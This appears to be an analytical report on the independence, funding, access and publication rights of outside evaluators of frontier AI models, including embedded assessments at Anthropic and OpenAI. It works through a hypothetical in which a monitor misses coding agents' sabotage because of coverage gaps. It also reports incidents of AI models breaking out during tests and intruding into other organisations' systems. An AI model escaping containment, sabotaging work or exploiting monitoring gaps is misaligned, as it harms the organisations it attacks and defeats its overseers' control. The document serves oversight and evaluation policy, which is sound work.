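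Time is harder to provide because testing can delay a release. Anthropic alone released major models in June, July, September and November 2026. Four weeks of outside testing for each would have taken about 16 weeks in total and could have delayed every launch. Developers could instead give evaluators a near-final version for the first three weeks, to build and debug their tests, and hold back the finished version for only the fourth week, while evaluators repeat the most important tests on it.

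## Who is qualified and who is independent

Even with a month and full access to a model, an evaluator has to know what to test and be willing to report the results. The Code's rules on competence are fairly clear, but its definition of independence leaves out several common ties between evaluators and developers. In autumn 2026 the AI Office was still working out how to apply these rules.

### The Code's criteria

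Under Appendix 3.5, an outside evaluator is adequately qualified if it meets three criteria:

1. It has significant expertise in the systemic risk in question, and it is technically skilled and experienced in evaluating models.
2. It has appropriate procedures for information security.
3. It has agreed to protect confidential commercial information, if it needs access to any.

The criteria on security and confidentiality mainly protect the developer. The criterion on expertise combines two skills that few people have together. A virologist may know which laboratory steps most amateurs get wrong, but not notice when a model is refusing to answer rather than unable to. A machine-learning engineer may get detailed answers out of the model but not know whether they would work in a laboratory. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without the full range of skills subcontract or form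 consortia.

Requiring experience also gives developers some say over who qualifies. Anyone can practise on public models, but only a developer can let a group practise on an unreleased model or one that doesn't refuse requests. A university team that has never had such access will look less experienced than a team that has, even if the university's biologists are better.

None of the criteria requires the evaluator to understand the whole safety claim. A group well qualified to attack a biology filter may be unable to judge the developer's estimate of how many people would try to misuse the model. Bank supervisors, by contrast, wanted the people challenging a model to understand the business that used it as well as its mathematics.

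The Code defines independence separately. An evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and must be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. In its account of the July workshop, the European Commission used a slightly different test, freedom from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Influence is broader than dependence. For example, a firm that earns 3 per cent of its income from a developer hardly depends on it, but wanting to keep the account may still influence the firm's managers.

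Neither wording sets a threshold, such as a maximum share of income, or a period after which an old tie stops mattering. Both cover only an evaluator's ties to the developer whose model is being tested, not ties to a rival or to an investor with shares in several AI companies.

The EU has stricter rules for some of its own advisers. Applicants to the AI Act's scientific panel must have no current employment or consultancy ties with AI developers, and must declare financial stakes and any affiliations of close relatives that might seem to compromise them, according to CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation*. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Ohio bill, introduced in December 2025, which would create a voluntary licence for verification organisations that can show independence from the AI industry, not just from an individual developer.

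### The AI Office's scoring system

The AI Office presented its proposed scoring system at the workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limited the workshop's subject to organisations that developers engage under the Code, excluding the scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

The participants liked the proposal overall, but they asked for clarification of the scoring and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, where the Code's definition is vaguest. The Office responded at the workshop and in a written report on 21 October. It describes these answers as its current views, which may change as the field develops.

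How the Office combines the scores will matter as much as the criteria, because adding them together could let an evaluator's skill make up for its lack of independence. Suppose the Office gave up to five points each for subject expertise, testing experience, security, financial independence and management independence, with a pass mark of 15 out of 25. A firm partly owned by the developer could score full marks on the first three, zero on financial independence and one on management independence, and pass with 16.

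If evaluators instead needed at least three points on every criterion, this firm would fail. A university laboratory that scored well on everything except security would also fail, but it could fix that by using a secure room at the developer's offices. A minimum for each criterion fits the logic of effective challenge better.

Strict minimums, however, would shrink an already small field, and every group that fails to meet them would make it easier for a developer to claim that it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Office could reduce this problem by publishing the reasons for low scores, so that evaluators know what to change.

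### Four sources of dependence

An evaluator can depend on a developer because the developer chooses it, pays it or decides whether it gets access to the next model. It can also have ties to the industry through its staff and funders. Any of these can affect its report, even if nobody makes a threat.

A developer's choice of evaluator can affect the findings even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent groups would each attack the same biology filter differently, and the filter would block 99 per cent of dangerous requests in one group's test but only 85 per cent in another's. A developer that knows their methods can hire the group likely to report 99 per cent and get a favourable report in which every word is true. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations usually happen because a company either agrees to them or commissions and pays for them.

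The share of an evaluator's income that comes from the developer matters more to its independence than the size of the fee. A $500,000 contract hardly matters to a global consultancy but could be half of a small laboratory's budget. When that contract is up for renewal, even an honest laboratory director might prefer to write "we found limited evidence of risk" than "the safeguards failed".

The prospect of future access can have the same effect, even when no money is involved. Drawing on earlier research, Adan and colleagues describe how researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access, even if nobody censors them. They therefore include continuity, the ability to keep evaluating over time, among the conditions for independence. When they code evaluation projects, they count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control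 for as long as it lasts, but free computing credits from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

The independence of staff and funders is harder to assess. People with experience of frontier models often gained it at a frontier company and may hope to return to one. Their former colleagues may have built the model they are testing. Donors may own shares in the company being evaluated, or may fund evaluators because they already believe AI is dangerous. These ties and beliefs can make a report more lenient or more severe.

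### Four hard cases

METR, which relies on donations, is the nearest real example of a non-profit evaluator that takes no fee. It doesn't have to please developers to get paid, but it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Its donors may also value it largely for that access, so a developer that shut METR out could damage its funding too.

Taken literally, the Code's ban on operational dependence would disqualify this non-profit and everyone else who tests models before release, because they can't do the work without the developer's cooperation. The AI Office therefore has to decide which kinds of dependence are acceptable. A contract that covered all of a developer's releases for two years would make a critical report much less risky for the evaluator than separate agreements for each model. The Code's commitment not to retaliate doesn't remove this risk, because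 it protects only evaluators who test models already on the market and doesn't oblige a developer to appoint anyone again.

Accenture is a harder case. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy would evaluate and red-team its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. The two companies already had a multi-year partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large companies.

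Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic for survival, so it could pass a narrow test of financial dependence. Faculty, the unit that does the work, might fail if the AI Office applied the test to it alone. Accenture as a whole would struggle to pass a test of influence, because a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its sales of services built on Claude. For much the same reason, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited.

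Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company is paying Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) required, among other things, that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally, and named Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture can meet these requirements only if being paid by Anthropic and selling services based on its product don't count as depending on it.

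*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) raised similar concerns earlier about private evaluators, such as the data company Scale AI, that work for developers and also rank their models. It warned of financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and of biases that can distort results even when an evaluator acts in good faith.

A government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is funded by taxpayers and has no product to sell. It still needs the developer's permission wherever testing is voluntary, as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 showed. Its government may also want AI companies to invest in the country and businesses to adopt their products. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes both trust and adoption as dependent on a shared understanding of how AI systems behave. Promoting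 adoption is compatible with honest testing, but officials who want adoption may not welcome a finding that delays it.

Public funding also doesn't guarantee that institutes design their own tests, and an institute's independence helps little if the test it runs measures the wrong thing. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. They give the EU AI Office as an example of a participant that ran tests others had designed.

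Finally, an evaluator may get its money from an investor in AI companies. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is an unusual example because the investor competes with the developer being assessed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a severe report on OpenAI's models could benefit one of Goodfire's owners. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI could easily dismiss an unwelcome finding by pointing to the investment, and that alone makes Goodfire a weaker challenger.

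The table sets out these cases. "Voluntary" means that the developer can refuse.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access to the next model | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit that takes no fee | Developer | Donors | Voluntary | Staff and donors may have links to AI companies |
| Accenture, testing Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture's own investment | Voluntary | Sells services that use Claude |
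| Government institute | Developer, where testing is voluntary | Taxpayers | Voluntary in most cases | Government may want investment and adoption |
| Goodfire, assessing OpenAI | OpenAI | — | Voluntary | Investment from Anthropic, a rival |

The evaluators' funding sources differ widely, but the developer always decides who gets access to its next model. Changing who pays would therefore increase Accenture's independence more than the non-profit's.

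### AEF-1 and its critic

Evaluators have tried to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which the non-profit research lab Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard sets conditions on access, time and resources, and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete.

For independence, AEF-1 requires that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes questions such as whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. A competitor may hold equity in the evaluator, but the evaluator must disclose it.

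The AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on 18 September 2026, the same day that Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. The signatories say that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no "other significant commercial business" with them and accept no reward that depends on the findings. Accenture would probably fail the first condition, although it could dispute whether its other business with Anthropic is "significant". The signatories also call for funding that evaluators can still count on after an unflattering report. The Forum names Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1.

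Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's own members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he mapped the links between the Forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. He found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He used AI extensively to make the map and invited readers to report errors.

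He judges these ties by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details of a conflict. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell shareholders paying for the groups that check the companies' environmental claims. Most people would be suspicious. The comparison is imperfect, because many donors to AI safety groups give out of fear of what AI companies are building, and such donors are as likely to welcome a severe report as a lenient one. But this addresses only the concern about favouring industry. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both industry and ideological capture, and an evaluator whose donors expect catastrophe could be open to the latter.

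People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post on 3 December, arguing that the standard has gaps that medical journals closed long ago. Four of them bear on the cases above:

- **Past and future jobs.** The checklist question on employment covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.
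- **Rivals.** AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor of the developer to control the evaluator.
- **Relatives and friends.** In a satirical example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to start an evaluator, and takes a well-paid job offer from the company while evaluating it. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch this.
- **Donors.** The people who fund an evaluator may hold stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose.

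Bak-Coleman gives three examples of the gap on employment. One person who assessed Anthropic for METR in November 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment read "No". A former OpenAI consultant, whom the company credited as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not include his previous job.

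The failures in these examples vary. METR disclosed the job talks even though the checklist question did not require it, and Bak-Coleman links to those disclosures as his source. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers all three people, but it lets evaluators decide what is relevant. A question about the past four years would leave them less discretion.

The gap on job offers seems the most serious. The small size of the field doesn't justify it, since an evaluator can take someone off the work once job talks begin. Rules on past employment need more care, because a four-year ban on former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the most capable testers. A compromise used by American heart specialists might suit AI. According to Bak-Coleman, someone with a relevant commercial tie may join the discussion of a clinical guideline but may not vote on the recommendations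 the tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help build a test of OpenAI's model while others wrote the conclusions.

The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the second post. Even with better disclosure, the developer would still control future access, and Bak-Coleman lists this control among the problems that AEF-1 cannot address.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

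The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new system over two years with 473 plants, randomly assigning roughly half of them to it.

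The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the plant.
3. Independent technical teams measured a random sample of the same sources again, covering about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

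Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59 per cent did. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

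Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. The worst polluters had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central pool or the rechecks. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

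### What carries over to AI

Under either random assignment or central payment, an evaluator's chance of getting more work doesn't depend on whether its report is favourable, so it gains nothing by pleasing the developer. This holds whether there are four evaluators or forty, provided that the developer can't veto the choice of evaluator or quietly refuse access. Plants in Gujarat had to admit their auditors, but under the Code developers appoint their own evaluators.

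A small field can also defeat the purpose of assigning evaluators by lottery. If only three groups can test how much a model helps with biological weapons, and one has a contract with a rival developer while another is busy, the lottery can only pick the third. The same few evaluators will also deal with the same developers repeatedly, which gives both sides reasons to stay on good terms even if neither controls the assignment.

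Rechecks carry over to AI least well, because they need a measurement on which two honest teams would get much the same result. Suppose ten out of 100 evaluators soften their reports, and rechecks contradict nine of those ten. If honest chimney readings fail a recheck only 5 per cent of the time, the other 90 evaluators add about five contradictions, so about two-thirds of the contradicted reports are softened ones. If honest tests of an AI model disagree 30 per cent of the time, because one team writes better prompts or gives the model better tools, the 90 honest evaluators add 27 contradictions. Only a quarter of the contradicted reports are then softened ones, and punishing every contradiction would mostly punish honest evaluators.

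Paying evaluators for accuracy would fail for the same reason. It could even do harm, because an evaluator who expected the checking team to use standard methods would lose money by finding something unusual.

A second team can't easily establish how dangerous a model is, but it can already do a narrower recheck by reading the first team's transcripts, rerunning their code on the same version of the model and comparing the report's wording with the results. The second team would notice if the report described the model's help as "limited" when seven out of ten novices had produced a workable plan, but it would not catch a badly chosen test.

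### Schemes for paying and assigning evaluators

Most proposals for AI try to avoid having developers pay their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls on frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support a growing field. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together to provide the first round of funding.

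With a pooled fund, no evaluator depends on a single company. But the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own body, and the companies share some interests, such as avoiding tests that would delay everyone's releases. If the companies also appointed the fund's managers, evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole. Companies could pay for the fund without controlling it if its board came from outside and their contributions were compulsory.

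The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to accredit evaluators, fund them and secure their independence. It could match evaluators to developers and stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. But it would also concentrate power. An evaluator that disagreed with the clearinghouse about methods could lose both its accreditation and its income, and anyone who gained control of the clearinghouse would control the whole field.

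Governments could pay instead, either from taxes or through a levy on developers. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be financially independent without burdening taxpayers, which favours a levy. The cost looks manageable. If each of the 80 evaluations a year in the earlier estimate cost $1 million, a hypothetical but generous price, the total would be $80 million, a fifth of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest each year. Political control is a more serious objection than cost, because a government that wants to attract AI companies could cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrassed them.

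Governments could also commission the tests themselves. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare government agencies, companies and third parties as developers of evaluations. They treat companies' conflicts of interest as a central difficulty, but they also weigh the skills and information the work requires, where companies have the advantage. A public body that commissions a biology test will usually need help from people who know how the newest models behave.

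Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but regulate them. They propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies and can punish poor work. Cooling-off periods would make it harder to recruit evaluators in a field this small, because a tester who had to wait a year between jobs might never become one. An oversight board would need agreed standards for good work, which don't yet exist for most of these risks, but it could enforce conflict-of-interest rules immediately.

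Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator has received less attention than funding, although the developer's power to choose is the more basic problem. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, but only for its own evaluations, and it could not realistically do so for every release. Developers would also object that a randomly assigned evaluator might have weak security or links to a competitor.

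A restricted lottery would meet most of these objections. From the evaluators that the AI Office had scored as qualified and independent, the developer would exclude any with a conflict or poor security and name three for each risk. The Office would then draw one of the three. The developer could still leave out the strictest group, so the lottery would reduce its influence over the result but not remove it. Where only one or two groups qualify for a risk, the Office could settle for a fee fixed in advance and guaranteed access to the next several models, neither of which requires more evaluators.

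## Evaluators working inside the companies, and what they may publish

An evaluator with secure funding and a month to test a model that doesn't refuse requests still sees only the model, not how the developer uses AI internally, monitors it and handles accidents. The main proposed remedy is embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work, and usually work in the developer's offices.

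Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded assessment in September 2026 and had made their first arrangements by mid-November. OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower than its promise, and both companies have kept a say over which evidence the evaluators can publish.

### What testing a finished model misses

Suppose a company runs 5,000 copies of an unreleased model as coding agents. Another AI system, the monitor, reads what the agents do and flags anything suspicious for staff to review. The company claims it would catch an agent that sabotaged its work.

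Outside evaluators given the model and the monitor could stage 1,000 acts of sabotage and find that the monitor flags 95 per cent of them. They would not learn that one team had started 400 of the company's agents with an older tool, leaving only 92 per cent of agents covered by the monitor, or that staff get to only two-thirds of the flags in time. If every agent is equally likely to misbehave, the company would stop about 58 per cent of the sabotage (0.92 × 0.95 × 2/3). To find that out, the evaluators would need the company's internal records, and probably a conversation with an engineer who remembered the older tool.

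Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model. In their GovAI paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks from a company's internal use of AI, which they think outsiders can hardly assess without employee-like access. A company could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but they would struggle to verify its accuracy. The copy would also go out of date whenever staff gave the company's AI agents a new tool or permission.

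Accidents are hard to investigate from outside for similar reasons. Investigators may need the agents' transcripts, earlier versions of the model and the environment it ran in. Evaluators who already work at the company may know these systems and have the necessary contracts. They may also notice incidents the company has missed. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic had not detected these incidents at first.

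Embedding evaluators matters less for some other risks. A biosecurity group can measure how much a model helps novices without visiting the developer. But if the group needs the model's activations or gradients, it may be safer for the group to work on a company computer in a locked room than for the company to send them over the internet.

### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they start.

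| Question | Options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
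| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after set events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
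| Where do they take serious concerns? | Nowhere formal, a senior safety employee, the board, or government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; in time, government if these fail |

The paper recommends that evaluators get any additional information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. In the example of the 5,000 agents, evaluators who heard about the older tool could ask for its logs and would normally get them. If the contract had instead limited them to a list of systems, nobody would have thought to include a tool that most of the company had forgotten.

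The example also shows why the authors prefer continuous assessment. A three-week review in April might find the unmonitored agents, and the company might fix the problem in May. But no outside evaluator would be there to notice if another team introduced a new tool in June.

As one way to manage a developer's legal and reputational risk, the paper mentions exit clauses that would let the developer withdraw before the findings are published. These clauses would undermine the other options. If four reviews went well and one went badly, the developer could withdraw from the bad one and let the public see only the other four. The paper doesn't include exit clauses in its recommendations, and an evaluator would be wise to refuse them.

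On-site inspection is routine in banking, nuclear power and meat production, and the paper borrows many practical details from these industries. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, for instance, get a lockable office and read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. But public authorities with legal powers carry out these inspections, while embedded evaluators at AI companies have only the powers the companies agree to give them.

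### The first pilots and the September pledges

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues describe both exercises as valuable but limited by their small teams, short duration and narrow scope.

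In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

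OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to the same extent.

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September on minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. Besides the conditions on business ties and funding, the letter calls for:

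- access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff;
- several evaluation organisations at each company, free to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff;
- prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board;
- publication of findings and evidence, after a time-limited process in which the company may redact only to protect a short list of critical interests;
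- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, for unflattering conclusions.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from these conditions. The letter is still a useful standard for judging the companies' terms, because it was written before either company announced them.

### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the team has six members, who have company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools and systems close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

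The access closely matches the pledge. Six people is a small number for a company with Anthropic's range of models and internal uses, but Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be an unusual evaluator because it has been attacked by another company's escaped models.

### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

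On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from different stages of training.

| Assessor | Team and time | What it examines | What it publishes |
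|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| Goodfire | — | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Some findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | — |
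| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | One report, on released models only |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to challenging a safety claim. It will assess four statements:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
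3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Each of these could be false, and Apollo gets at least some of the internal evidence it needs to check them, such as training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Apollo is following the approach in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that embedded evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Its six people will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, compared with less than one for METR's pilot at Anthropic in March.

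METR can set its own priorities within its assignment, and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. But the assignment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. If a model misbehaved because of something that happened in another run, METR might not have the evidence.

The agreement with Transluce is the best documented. Transluce's staff will see the raw chains of thought of a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected internal tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

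### How far OpenAI's agreements fall short

Altman pledged employee-like access, but one of OpenAI's assessors says it doesn't have that access. The limits on talking to staff may matter most. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

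Through these channels, evaluators would learn things they didn't know to ask about. In the example of the 5,000 agents, the engineer who remembered the older tool might have complained about it on Slack months ago. An assessor who could speak only to approved staff from the monitoring team would probably hear about the monitor's 95 per cent success rate but not about that complaint.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. OpenAI may therefore be working towards its pledge in stages. Mowshowitz is less hopeful, noting that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.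 He still welcomes them, since nobody forced OpenAI to let these groups in.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn has added to the doubts. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. The three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But if they are right that their former colleagues are afraid, even approved employees may tell assessors less than they know.

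### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report appeared on 13 October, two days before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, and Reuters noted that the discussions had been changing quickly.

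Anthropic had held such control before. When METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic used neither power and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But an evaluator who knows the company can block a report may write more cautiously from the start, and readers would see no redaction.

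Under the new agreements, evaluators control their conclusions, but the companies still control much of the evidence. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese report. But it can redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that in November Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and "other non-public information". Apollo's terms add that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

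These powers are broader than the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, whereas the letter limits redactions to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The rule against redacting unfavourable findings helps only if someone can tell why the company redacted something. If an evaluator found that the monitor misses 400 agents, for example, the company could argue that publishing the detail would show attackers where to strike. That might be true, but the detail would also embarrass the company.

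OpenAI has placed two further restrictions on its assessors:

- **Internal-only models.** Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Risks from internal use are the main argument for embedding evaluators, so this is a serious gap. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full findings, but the public won't.
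- **What employees say.** Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it.

The restriction on conversations is easier to defend, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

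### The right to describe the limits

Apollo Research calls its right to describe the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

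Unless evaluators have the right to disclose what access they were refused, readers can't tell whether "We found no attempts at subversion" is based on every log or a tenth of them. If the report says the company refused access to the other nine-tenths, readers can give the finding less weight, and evaluators at other companies can ask whether they would face the same restriction.

The right also gives a company a reason to withhold less, because each refusal may be made public. But it can't replace the missing evidence. If a report concludes that a company's monitoring is adequate and the company has blacked out the supporting figures, readers have to take the evaluator's word for it. Readers who trust METR may accept this, but those who doubt its independence will learn very little. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, argues that safety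 standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

### The case for trade secrets

The companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. An embedded evaluator will see and hear more than any remote tester, including things outside the assignment, such as a diagram on a whiteboard or a conversation at lunch. Some of this knowledge would be valuable to a rival even if nobody wrote it down. For example, an evaluator could easily remember how an engineer usually fixes a failing training run, which is hard to cover in a confidentiality agreement.

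Evaluators can also be hacked. In an August 2026 update, METR (2026) described two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses. Working on company machines in company offices reduces this risk because less of the company's material reaches the evaluator's own network.

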